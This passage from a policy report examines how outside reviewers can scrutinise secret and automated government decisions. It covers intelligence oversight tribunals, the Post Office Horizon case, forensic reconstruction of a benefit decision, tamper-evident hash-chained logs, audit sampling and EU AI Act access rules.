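Neither a published inquiry nor a report to Congress would compensate anyone in Minab, and American courts are unlikely to award compensation. The main federal law on claims against the government excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. In 2010 a federal appeals court also refused to judge a 1998 missile strike on a Sudanese medicine factory because it considered the decision to attack a political question. The Pentagon can make voluntary payments to civilians harmed by its operations, but they have no right to payment.

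The UN mission called on both governments to compensate victims in full, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). In its briefing for UN talks in June, Human Rights Watch asked states to give people accessible ways to obtain a remedy for harm involving military AI. It also wants common standards for reviewing attacks afterwards, and a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have adopted safeguards.

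The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and a commander may say there was no time to check a target. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chose a faster method of attack should not be able to use the resulting lack of time as an excuse. If courts or claims bodies accepted this, a family making a claim could rely on the speed of the campaign without having to prove exactly what the software had done.

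Governments can also pay without admitting fault or disclosing secrets. Germany paid US$5,000 to each family affected by the tanker bombing, while its courts rejected claims for damages. The Dutch government funded rebuilding projects in Hawija instead of compensating individuals. Such payments can arrive years before an inquiry ends, but the state that carried out the attack decides whether to pay and how much.

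## Whether outsiders can review secret decisions

Several democracies already let people from outside their intelligence agencies read those agencies' secrets, under rules that make leaking a crime. Secrecy is the armed forces' best reason for keeping outsiders away from inquiries like the one into Minab, because outside review could expose sources to the enemy, and an ally may stop sharing intelligence if it thinks strangers will read it. But the secrets that intelligence agencies already show to outsiders are equally sensitive.

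### Four models of review with access to secrets

| Body | Members | What it can see | What its conclusions do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Judges and senior lawyers | Whatever it requires the agency to hand over; it can also have inspectors sent in | Bind; it can award compensation and order the destruction of data |
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | A chair and three to six others, whom the government appoints | Anything a department holds on the subject, including legal advice but not cabinet secrets | Recommend |
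| The Netherlands' TIB and CTIVD | TIB: three members, at least two with long experience as judges. CTIVD: legal and technical experts | TIB: the minister's approval and the reasons for it. CTIVD: the services' systems, files and staff | TIB: binds before an operation starts. CTIVD: binds on complaints and some cyber operations, otherwise recommends |
| US Data Protection Review Court | Judges from outside the government, sitting in threes | The classified record of the complaint, and more on request | Bind the intelligence agencies |

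The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about covert surveillance by Britain's intelligence agencies, police and other public bodies. Singh (2025), in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, a lecture he gave just after stepping down as the tribunal's president, explains that complainants often need only say what they believe happened, and the tribunal then investigates. When one police force said it held nothing relevant, inspectors went to its offices at the tribunal's request, interviewed staff and reviewed the records. The tribunal dismisses the vast majority of complaints as "frivolous or vexatious", but some succeed. Scottish Legal News' *Former BBC journalist awarded £20,000 over unlawful MI5 surveillance* reports an award against the domestic security service MI5 and the Northern Ireland police for unlawfully obtaining the journalist's communications data.

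Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which began work in 2019, can examine any federal department's national security work without waiting for a complaint. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. In one review, it examined how the border agency selects air passengers for closer checks, partly by using computers to compare their details with risk indicators. NSIRA found that the border agency had not consistently justified its indicators, which created a risk of discrimination, and recommended improvements. It has since started a wider review of AI in national security, which was in progress in December 2025 (*Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

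In the Netherlands, two bodies review the intelligence services' secret operations. When a minister approves hacking or bulk interception, the TIB checks the approval first, and the operation cannot start if the TIB finds it unlawful. The CTIVD supervises what the services do afterwards and rules on complaints. A temporary law changed these powers in July 2024, after the government argued that the old checks were too slow. For operations against countries with offensive cyber programmes, the TIB now checks less in advance, while the CTIVD can order the services to stop an operation and destroy the data. The law also lets ministers appeal to the Council of State against either body's binding decisions. Bert Hubert, a technical expert on the TIB, resigned over the plan for the law in 2022. The law lasts at most four years, so parliament will have to settle the arrangement by mid-2028.

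The US Data Protection Review Court is part of the executive branch, despite its name. President Biden ordered its creation in 2022 so that companies could keep sending Europeans' personal data to America. Someone in the EU who suspects unlawful American surveillance can complain through a national data protection authority. An official under the Director of National Intelligence investigates, and the complainant can then ask the court to review the result.

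The EU's General Court upheld the wider data agreement in September 2025, according to Wery (2025) in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*. The US Supreme Court has since ruled against the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the agreement against companies. The European privacy group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that this ruling has major implications for the agreement. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that EU and US officials said in November 2026 that the agreement remained valid. The review court looks fragile in any case, because a president could abolish it by changing the order that created it, and President Trump has already removed members of another oversight board.

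### MI5's unlawfully held data

The British tribunal has examined computer systems in which MI5 stored and analysed data collected under warrants. The law required MI5 to review this data and delete what it no longer needed. Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, complained that MI5 had failed to do so for years.

According to *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (Edis, Lieven and Flint, 2023), MI5 accepted that it had known since May 2016 of a very high risk that it was breaking the rules. It did not tell the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who inspects the use of surveillance powers, about the serious problems until February 2019.

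The tribunal declared that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until April 2019. It also found that the Home Secretary had acted unlawfully by granting some warrants from December 2016 without adequately checking whether MI5 was following the rules. The claimants had relied on *Tameside*, the duty of inquiry that Huq wants courts to apply to officials who depend on AI. The ruling comes close to his proposal because the tribunal faulted the minister for continuing to approve warrants without finding out how MI5's systems handled the data.

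MI5 had begun to correct its failings before the ruling. An outside review made 14 recommendations, and a follow-up in February 2021 found that MI5 had strengthened its management of legal risks but had not finished the work. The tribunal saw no evidence of systemic failings after 2019.

The tribunal then refused almost everything else the claimants wanted. It would not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data, because either step "would be very damaging to national security". Most of the explanation is in a closed judgment that the claimants cannot read. The tribunal also refused damages, according to Blackstone Chambers, a set of barristers' chambers. Although it has binding powers and found more than four years of unlawful conduct, the tribunal granted only a declaration.

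The Dutch committee went further in a similar dispute. In June 2022 the CTIVD upheld a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom about five bulk datasets, which mostly contained information on people the services had no reason to investigate. The services had kept the datasets beyond the legal limit by declaring all their contents relevant. The CTIVD ordered them to destroy the data, and they said they would comply. The difference is partly practical, since five known datasets are easier to delete than data scattered across MI5's systems. But the Dutch government responded with the 2024 law, which lets ministers extend how long the services keep such datasets.

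### What the complainant loses

A complainant in a secret case usually has to miss part of the hearing. In the Apple case, the British government had reportedly ordered the company to keep the ability to decrypt customers' cloud data. Apple challenged the order, as did Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) explain that they divided a September hearing into three parts:

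- In the open part, all the parties attended in public.
- In the private part, Apple stayed but the campaigners had to leave.
- In the closed part, Apple had to leave as well.

A barrister called counsel to the tribunal attended all three parts and made arguments supporting whoever was absent. Counsel can cross-examine the agency's witnesses and press for more disclosure, but works for the tribunal and takes no instructions from the complainant.

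The tribunal has also heard cases on "assumed facts". Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that lawyers argued in public about what the law would be if an alleged surveillance programme existed, and the tribunal then applied its answer to the real facts in closed session. A complainant could win a point of law this way without learning what the agency had done.

Judges can resist unnecessary secrecy. In the Apple case the Home Secretary argued that even confirming the order's existence would harm national security. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), she said an investigation had found no government source for the press reports, but gave no details of it. She also produced no assessment showing that earlier disclosures in the case had done any damage. On 19 November the tribunal confirmed that the order exists, though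 it has yet to decide whether the order was lawful. Keenan and Basri say no British court or tribunal had ever publicly confirmed a specific surveillance-related order against the government's wishes. Most claimants cannot expect the same result, because the tribunal normally has to accept a minister's assessment of a security risk unless it is irrational or otherwise legally flawed.

#### Special advocates

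In other British courts, a person shut out of a closed hearing usually gets a special advocate, a security-cleared barrister who represents their interests. The special advocate can talk to the person freely before reading the secret evidence, but afterwards normally needs permission to communicate about the case.

Errors can go uncorrected when a special advocate cannot ask the people affected about secret evidence. Before the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, American analysts watched the driver load containers into his car and suspected explosives, but the containers held water. A special advocate who had seen the video could have pointed out that it did not show what was inside them. The driver's relatives knew, but the advocate could not have asked them without revealing what the drone had filmed. When a person's liberty is at stake, British and European courts require the government to disclose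 enough of its case for the person to respond. Other complainants have no general right to that much disclosure.

Closed hearings under this system are uncommon in the main civil courts. In the year to June 2025, ministers applied for them 12 times and other parties once, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026). Courts allowed them in 16 cases, some on applications from earlier years, and reversed no earlier permission.

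The American court also appoints a special advocate, who argues for the complainant's interests but is not the complainant's lawyer. The advocate can send the complainant written questions, but only if the questions reveal nothing secret.

#### Public summaries

A complainant may learn very little about the result from a public summary. The American court sends everyone the same statement, that it either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy. The British tribunal may say only that it has made no determination in the complainant's favour. Singh explains that this can mean the agency either had no interest in the person or watched them lawfully. These answers protect operations but give the complainant almost nothing on which to base an appeal.

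A longer summary can still omit the most important information. After the ruling on MI5's data, Privacy International asked the tribunal to reopen earlier judgments because MI5 had failed to disclose a problem while the tribunal was deciding them. MI6 had also released a heavily redacted letter about weaknesses in its own systems. The judges refused in *Privacy International v Secretary Of State For Foreign, Commonwealth And Development Affairs* (Singh and Lieven, 2024). They concluded that full disclosure would probably not have changed the earlier results, but gave most of their reasons in a closed judgment. Privacy International had to argue about the importance of passages it could not read, and it had no right of appeal.

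### When secret evidence is false

A cleared reviewer may also receive false evidence. In the earlier bulk-data case, a witness from the eavesdropping agency GCHQ had to substantially correct his evidence after the tribunal asked for more detail. He had relied on his own understanding, and GCHQ searched for the underlying documents only after the tribunal's request.

The case of Agent X was more serious. A woman known as Beth sued MI5, alleging that Agent X, her former partner and an MI5 informant, had abused her. MI5 told three courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that he was an informant, but one of its officers had told the BBC journalist De Simone that he was. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* explains that the policy kept key evidence from Beth. Special advocates did not protect her, because MI5 had misled them too, according to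 De Simone.

The Commissioner's inspectors read MI5's own files and concluded in a draft report of February 2023 that it had departed from the policy. IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office* says that MI5 "robustly asserted" the opposite, and that the Commissioner wrote in December 2023 to ask for supporting documents. A reviewer who can search the files has an advantage over a judge who depends on a witness statement. But De Simone had first-hand knowledge of what the officer said, and the closed hearings excluded him.

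In July 2026, IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) announced findings of "serious and systemic failures" at MI5. The Home Secretary promised stronger oversight and MI5's head accepted how serious the failures were, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). MI5 had already apologised to Beth, paid her compensation and dropped its secrecy claim about Agent X. Her representatives expected that dropping the claim would let her take a fuller part in her own case, according to Centre for Women's Justice's *High Court rejects MI5's inadequate attempts to explain its false evidence*.

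### What carries over to targeting

Giving outside reviewers access to secrets works fairly well in military cases too. In 2016 the CTIVD published a review of how Dutch military intelligence contributed to targeting. British judges have read secret assessments of air strikes in a case about arms sales to Saudi Arabia, and the Ministry of Justice lists both open and closed judgments in that case. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2019 that ministers had acted irrationally by not trying to assess whether past Saudi strikes in Yemen had broken the law of war. But the judges were reviewing ministers' decisions on export licences and did not have to decide whether any pilot or commander had acted lawfully.

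#### Wartime pace

Approval in advance is poorly suited to automated decisions that must be made quickly. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, imagines a commander who has 90 seconds to act on a target recommendation from an ally's AI model, including 30 seconds for the legal officer's advice. No board could consider the case in that time, and the Dutch have already cut back advance checks on cyber operations that move much more slowly.

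An outside body could still approve the targeting system before a war, or examine lists of targets that planners prepare well in advance. Review after a strike is possible however fast the targeting was, provided somebody kept records. The Cove proposes that units record the model, its confidence score, how they verified the target and any doubts about the training data. These records could help a reviewer with security clearance.

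#### Coalition partners' data

An ally that supplies intelligence usually keeps control over who else may see it. NSIRA's legal right of access covers foreign intelligence that a Canadian department holds, so governments can give their own reviewers access to what an ally sent, but no national reviewer can demand material the ally didn't share. In the Australian scenario, the partner's analysts have spent 16 hours studying the target's movements, and the commander has never met them. An Australian reviewer investigating the strike would be in much the same position as the Dutch commission on Hawija.

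Intelligence reviewers have not solved this problem either. In 2018 the Dutch oversight body, the CTIVD, and its counterparts in four other European countries reported on parallel investigations into data sharing between their countries' intelligence agencies. Each could examine only its own country's side, and secrecy laws stopped them from comparing classified findings.

#### Foreign victims

The American court shows that a government can open secret review to foreigners, even those who cannot prove that it spied on them. But only people from countries or groups of countries that the attorney general designates can complain. The United States opened this review because the EU could otherwise have restricted data transfers, and families in Minab have no comparable influence.

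European law goes a little further. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain owed privacy rights to two people living abroad, because any interception of their messages would have happened in Britain. That reasoning does not help someone killed by a missile abroad. Afghan families have challenged British military police investigations into alleged killings by special forces, but the courts have paused two of those cases until a public inquiry finishes.

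A body like NSIRA avoids the problem because it can open a review without a complainant. It is probably the best of the four models to adapt for targeting. The families would still have no right to take part, so the reviewer would need another way to hear from people who knew the place and the victims.

#### Commanders' discretion

The law of war leaves much to commanders' judgement, such as how much expected civilian harm a military advantage can justify. Many governments want to keep similar flexibility for AI. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, examines a declaration, which 54 states had endorsed, that asks military personnel to use "appropriate care" with AI. She takes this to mean making conscious decisions based on the system's function, the person's training, knowledge of the target and the law.

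A reviewer could check most of those things without deciding whether to attack. The British tribunal similarly decides whether an agency acted lawfully and does not choose whom to watch. But a reviewer who deferred to the commander on the target and to the minister on what to keep secret might have little left to examine.

Under the declaration, states should make military AI auditable by "their relevant defense personnel". This would not give outsiders access, so a cleared civilian reviewer would need separate authority from national law.

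## What evidence and system access a reviewer needs

A reviewer cannot explain an automated decision if nobody kept the data behind it, even with the right security clearance. When an ombudsman asked NatWest why its credit scoring had refused Mr O, the bank said it had no information, so her legal power to demand documents produced nothing.

How much evidence and access a reviewer needs depends on the dispute. A payslip may be enough to show that someone qualified for a benefit. To find out why the software refused the claim, and whether it wrongly refused other people's claims, the reviewer needs access to the system and to the people who run it.

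### The cost of presuming that the computer was right

The Post Office cases show what can happen when outsiders cannot examine a system and its records. From 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the sub-postmaster who ran the branch had to cover it. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, false accounting and similar offences, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. People decided whether to prosecute, but Horizon's figures were often the main evidence.

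Until 2000, prosecutors in England had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its output. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Sub-postmasters could see little beyond their own screens and printouts. The evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's transaction data and its log of known errors, but sub-postmasters found it hard to argue for disclosure of those records unless they could already point to a fault. Lee Castleton represented himself when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000. He lost in 2007 and had to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

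When 555 sub-postmasters later sued together, the Post Office resisted handing over the error log, arguing among other things that it belonged to Fujitsu, but the claimants eventually got it. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

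It was a mistake to presume that the computer was working correctly while one side held all the records that could rebut this. The presumption has some basis, because most computers work most of the time and nobody can prove that a large system has no bugs. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the rule. A review body could treat a disputed output as unproven until the deciding body hands over its error logs and change records. Terry Carney did something similar in Robodebt when he ruled that the department had to prove the debt.

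### What each kind of access can show

Black-box access lets a reviewer submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the reviewer inspect the code, model and data.

| Access | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | The reasons the deciding body gives, and the data it says mattered | Whether the software really worked that way |
| Case documents | Whether the facts about the person were right | How the software used those facts |
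| Logs | When the system ran, and often the version, inputs and result | Anything the designers chose not to record |
| Black-box queries | How the result changes when an input changes | Faults that appear only with inputs nobody tries |
| A rerun on the version then in use | Whether the saved data lead to the recorded result | Whether the rule or model was any good |
| White-box access | Rules, thresholds and training data, including rules that rarely apply | What officials did with the result |
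| Interviews with staff and suppliers | Why someone chose a threshold, and which faults people knew about | Whatever people have forgotten or would rather not mention |

An explanation is the easiest of these to get and the weakest evidence that a decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) discusses an applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This is odd enough that the model is probably wrong about some applicant like her, but it doesn't show that the model was wrong about her, so the lender can reasonably refuse to change its decision.

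They identify three kinds of evidence that should change a lender's decision about a loan applicant, even by the lender's own standards. The lender may have had a wrong fact about her, and correcting it would reverse the result. It may have ignored a fact that would outweigh the prediction. Or other models, equally well supported by evidence, may disagree about her case. She might discover the first two from her own records, but to establish the third, someone has to build or obtain the other models.

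Court records also suggest that explanations do little on their own. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Among the finished cases, claimants who had obtained at least some evidence of how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109, while those with none succeeded in one of 11. Four claimants had detailed explanations but no such evidence, and all four lost.

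These figures don't show that access would have changed the outcome of the losing cases. Lawyers tend to drop cases they cannot prove, as Stewart acknowledges, and claimants with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. A single person classified every case and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. That rule would tend to put the better-argued cases in the group with access.

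### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose a city's software refuses a woman's application for housing support because she scored 41 and the pass mark is 50. A reviewer with full forensic access could proceed as follows.

1. Order the city and its supplier to preserve everything. Automatic deletion may already be running, so this should come before any argument about what the reviewer is entitled to see.
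2. Identify the version that made the decision. This includes the rule tables, pass mark and settings as well as the program, because the city could have changed any of them without installing new software.
3. Recover the inputs as they stood on the day, since the current file may contain later corrections. The saved inputs give the woman a monthly income of €1,900 and four changes of address in two years. Her own papers show €1,400 and one move.
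4. Run the saved inputs through an isolated copy of the old version.
5. Compare the new result with the recorded one. Another 41 is good evidence that the reviewer has the right version and data, while a 47 would mean that something is missing.
6. Correct one input at a time. With the right income she scores 46, and with the right number of moves she scores 48, so neither correction alone would have got her the support. The two together give her 53, which is why the reviewer also has to try combinations.
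7. Find out what the official saw, and for how long. The screen showed the score and a red warning but not the address history, and the official had the file open for nine seconds.

The reviewer would then ask where the wrong inputs came from. If the city's database had counted each spelling of the woman's street as a new address, the same fault would probably affect many other applicants.

The nine seconds suggest that the official exercised no meaningful judgement, in which case the law on automated decisions may apply. But the length of time a file was open is not conclusive. This official might have read the application on paper beforehand, and another might have left a file open for a long time without reading it. The reviewer would therefore need to interview the official and compare the timing with other cases.

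A rerun that matches the original result does not show that the decision was right. Anyone who reran Robodebt's software on the same tax records would have got the same false debts, because the fault was in the method.

### What breaks a reconstruction

Many databases keep only the latest value of each item. If the city overwrites the woman's income when she sends in a payslip, the reviewer can no longer see the figure the software used. Rebuilding the inputs from her papers would show only what the software should have received. The simplest protection is to save a copy of the inputs with each decision.

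Model updates create a similar difficulty. If a reviewer tests the current version, it may approve an applicant whom the earlier version refused, and the organisation can then say that the system works. Stewart proposes that organisations be required to test the version that made the decision, and that reviewers hold missing evidence against an organisation that failed to keep it. That would give organisations a reason to store old versions, though one that rents a model over the internet may have no copy.

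Some systems can give different answers to the same case. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can also change the output. When reviewing a decision by such a system, the reviewer should run the case many times. If the system refuses an applicant in 70 of 100 runs, the reviewer still cannot say why it refused her originally, and only a record of the original output would help with that. But the reviewer now knows that someone with identical facts could have been approved, which is a good reason to set the decision aside.

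The hardest obstacle may be a supplier that the reviewer has no power over. The company that scored Houston's teachers kept its method secret from both the school district and the teachers. A reviewer can order a public body to hand over what it holds, but if a supplier abroad holds the logs, the order may not produce them. Public bodies could avoid much of this problem by writing reviewers' access into the contract before they buy a system, including the right to interview the supplier's engineers.

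### Logs that reveal tampering

A reviewer also needs some assurance that nobody edited the log after the dispute began. A hash-chained log provides this by attaching a short code, called a hash, to every entry. Each hash is calculated from its entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash.

A toy version needs only pencil and paper. It starts with the code 500. For each decision, it multiplies the previous code by 7, adds 13 times the applicant's score, and keeps the last three digits. Someone could later change the second applicant's score from 48 to 58.

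| Entry | Original score | Original code | Score after tampering | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 306 | 62 | 306 |
| 2 | 48 | 766 | 58 | 896 |
| 3 | 71 | 285 | 71 | 195 |

The third applicant's code has changed even though her score has not. In this toy version, a cheat could easily find another change that gives the right code. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

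If only the city holds the chain, an insider could change the score and recalculate all the codes after it. The city therefore has to give the latest code to someone else, for example by sending it to the review body every evening. If the review body received 285 on the day, a log that now ends in 195 cannot be the original.

The chain can show that the entries have not changed since the last code was sent outside the organisation, but not that they were true when the system wrote them or that the system recorded every decision. A reviewer can test completeness by comparing the log with the decision letters that people received.

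A reviewer can check that they have the right version of the software if the agency published a hash of the program, model and settings before switching the system on. This hash, known as a cryptographic commitment, reveals nothing useful about the system, but in a later dispute the reviewer can calculate the hash of the files the agency hands over and compare the two. Each log entry should also include the hash of the version that produced it, because otherwise the agency could publish the hash of one system and run another.

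Committing to a small piece of information takes more care. If an agency published only the hash of a score between 0 and 100, anyone could calculate all 101 possible hashes and find the match. The agency can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the score before hashing it, then giving the reviewer that number later. Zero-knowledge proofs, a more advanced method, can show that a committed program produced a particular result without revealing the program, but they still require a lot of computation for large models.

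### When one case is not enough

Reconstructing one decision may expose a fault without showing how many people it affected. If the reviewer knows exactly what the fault is, the best method is to search every decision for it. In the housing example, the city could rerun all its refusals with the address errors corrected. Sampling is more useful when the reviewer does not yet know what is wrong, or when someone has to judge each case by hand.

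If 2% of decisions share a fault, the chance that a random case is free of it is 0.98, and the chance that 150 random cases are all free of it is 0.98^150, or about 0.048. A reviewer who examines 150 random cases therefore has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one with the fault.

However, a reviewer may examine an affected case without noticing the fault. If the reviewer would notice it in only half of the affected cases, the chance of finding it falls to 78%, and the reviewer would need to examine about 300 cases to raise it back to 95%.

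If a reviewer examines 300 random cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. This is called the 95% upper bound, because at a 1% error rate, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. When no errors are found, dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of the bound. A system that makes 100,000 decisions a year could therefore get almost 1,000 wrong even if the reviewer found no errors in the sample. If the reviewer instead found six errors, the best estimate of the error rate would be 2%, with a plausible range from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%.

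A fault can also be concentrated in a small group. If 5% of applicants live in rural areas, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if the reviewer finds no errors in those 15 cases, the error rate among rural applicants could still be 18%. A reviewer who suspects a problem there should therefore draw a separate, larger sample of rural cases.

This arithmetic does not work for complaints because, like the appeals against American insurers, they are not a random sample. Complaints are still a good guide to where to look, and may reveal a rare fault that a random sample would probably miss.

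### What the AI Act requires

#### Logs

The EU's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, such systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty, like the Act's other main duties on high-risk systems, will start in December 2027 at the earliest.

A log for a benefits system could arguably satisfy Article 12 of the EU AI Act without containing everything a reviewer would need to rerun one person's case. The article's stated purposes for logging are to identify risks and major changes to the system, and to help providers and users monitor it. It sets detailed minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use, the data that led to a match and the people who checked the match.

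Logs may also leave out what the official did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a record of inputs, outputs and model versions is inadequate when a person and an AI system work together, because many serious failures come from how people delegated or oversaw the work. In the housing example, such a log would show the score of 41 but not the nine seconds.

Both the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* set out. The log of a refusal dated 10 January 2028 could therefore be deleted in July of that year, before many people had finished an internal review. Complaints to a regulator can take much longer, and the drivers who complained about Uber waited six years for a fine. The Act also requires the period to suit the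 system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that an agency must keep logs at least until the time for appeals has passed. Each duty covers only logs under that organisation's control, which may not include those that a separate hosting company holds.

#### Inspection

The Act gives its main inspection powers to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce it. They can get full access to a provider's documentation and its training and testing data sets where they need it for their work. The European Commission's *Article 74* allows access to source code only if the code is needed to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests based on the provider's data and documents have not settled the question.

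The Act also helps a regulator that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model from a supplier further up the chain. The regulator can ask the EU's AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments also empowered the AI Office to order companies to preserve data and documents. This power covers only the systems the office itself supervises, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. It goes beyond the ordinary powers of national regulators, who would often need it just as much.

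Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights could previously request documents themselves. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, they must go through the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain the documents from the company if necessary. If the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were infringed, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test, and it must involve them closely. While the amendments were under discussion, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* asked for changes so that such bodies could "promptly and effectively obtain, understand and use" the information.

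These powers are for checking whether a product complies with the Act. A regulator might find that a system meets every requirement even though it was wrong about a particular applicant. The articles give a tribunal or ombudsman no general right of inspection, so it would have to rely on its own statute or on being one of the bodies its government has listed under Article 77.

### Trade secrets and source code

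#### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

EU data protection law gives individuals more help, as an Austrian dispute over a €10 phone contract shows. A phone company refused a customer, CK, the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain personal details "equal weighting". But the information it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good, so that information could not have fully explained the refusal.

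A Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value each item had received, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency had to explain to a woman it had assessed the procedure and principles it had actually applied, including any difference between the real result and the one it had told her about. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result.

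The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The data protection authority or court that receives the disputed material must instead weigh the interests on both sides and decide how much the person may see.

This arrangement works well for a reviewer, who can examine the formula even if the customer cannot, but less well for the customer. The court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and Huang and Grote consider the kind of explanation the court suggested poor at revealing faulty data. Enforcement was also slow. More than five years after an Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, she was still trying to enforce the ruling.

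#### The BOSCO ruling

Spain's Supreme Court went further with software that the government owned. The program, BOSCO, checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Configuration errors reportedly kept thousands of vulnerable people from getting the discount. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for BOSCO's technical documentation in 2018. Lower courts refused access to the source code. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* reversed them in September 2025 and ordered the government to provide the code. According to Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code*, the ruling means that the state cannot use intellectual property to block public scrutiny.

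BOSCO was a strong case for openness because the program applies published rules on who gets public help. If the code departs from those rules, the government seems to have no legitimate secret to protect. An agency that rents a commercial fraud-detection model could argue more convincingly that disclosure would harm its supplier or help criminals.

Source code would also not fully explain an individual refusal. An expert could use it to check whether BOSCO follows the regulations, but could not use it to find out what information other government databases supplied about a particular widow on a particular day. The expert would also have to trust that the government had released the version it was running, unless the government had published a hash of that version in advance.

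### Sealed access and the objections to it

Companies and agencies object that opening a system to outsiders would expose trade secrets and personal data and help people attack or manipulate it. These are good arguments against publishing everything, but weaker ones against letting a few reviewers see the material under seal.

Experts can examine the code and data in a secure room, on a computer with no outside connection, and take away only notes that someone has checked for secrets. That person should be independent of the company, which could otherwise remove the findings along with the secrets. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, police, immigration and asylum authorities that build their own high-risk systems keep the technical documents on their premises, but regulators' staff with security clearance can demand immediate access or a copy.

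Privacy is a harder problem than trade secrecy, because the reviewer may need hundreds of other people's files to find a pattern. The agency can replace names with codes and keep the key separately, though someone might still recognise a neighbour from an unusual combination of facts. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the judges said that other people's data, like trade secrets, should go to the authority or court. The AI Act requires regulators to collect only what they strictly need and to delete it when they no longer need it. They would have to be careful not to delete evidence while an appeal was still possible.

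The security risk from sealed access is small if reviewers protect the material properly, but a review body that stored the code of many government systems would attract hackers. It would be safer to leave the code with the agency, under a preservation order, and send experts to examine it there.

#### Gaming

The Dutch government kept SyRI's risk indicators secret because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. This fear is most reasonable for fraud detection and much less so for an ordinary benefit, since knowing that a payment depends on income does not help someone hide wages that their employer reports directly to the government.

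Stewart would let a person who receives an unfavourable decision submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case, which he considers too few for anyone to map the system. For fraud detection and national security, only licensed representatives could run the tests. Huang and Grote also favour giving people a limited number of queries. If a system uses 20 inputs, 50 queries are enough to change each input separately but not to test all 190 possible pairs. A person could therefore easily miss an error that appears only when two inputs change together, as in the housing example.

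An organisation could also cheat by programming its system to recognise test queries and treat them more favourably, much as Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests. Stewart suggests unannounced tests, compulsory logs showing whether test queries received the same processing as real ones, and penalties for treating them differently.

Sealed access also puts the person who complained at a disadvantage because, as in secret intelligence cases, they cannot correct evidence they cannot see. In the housing example, an expert in a secure room might accept that the woman had moved four times, when she could have told them she had moved once. Reviewers should therefore show people all the data about themselves, even when the formula has to stay secret.

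### Whether reviewers need to see inside the system

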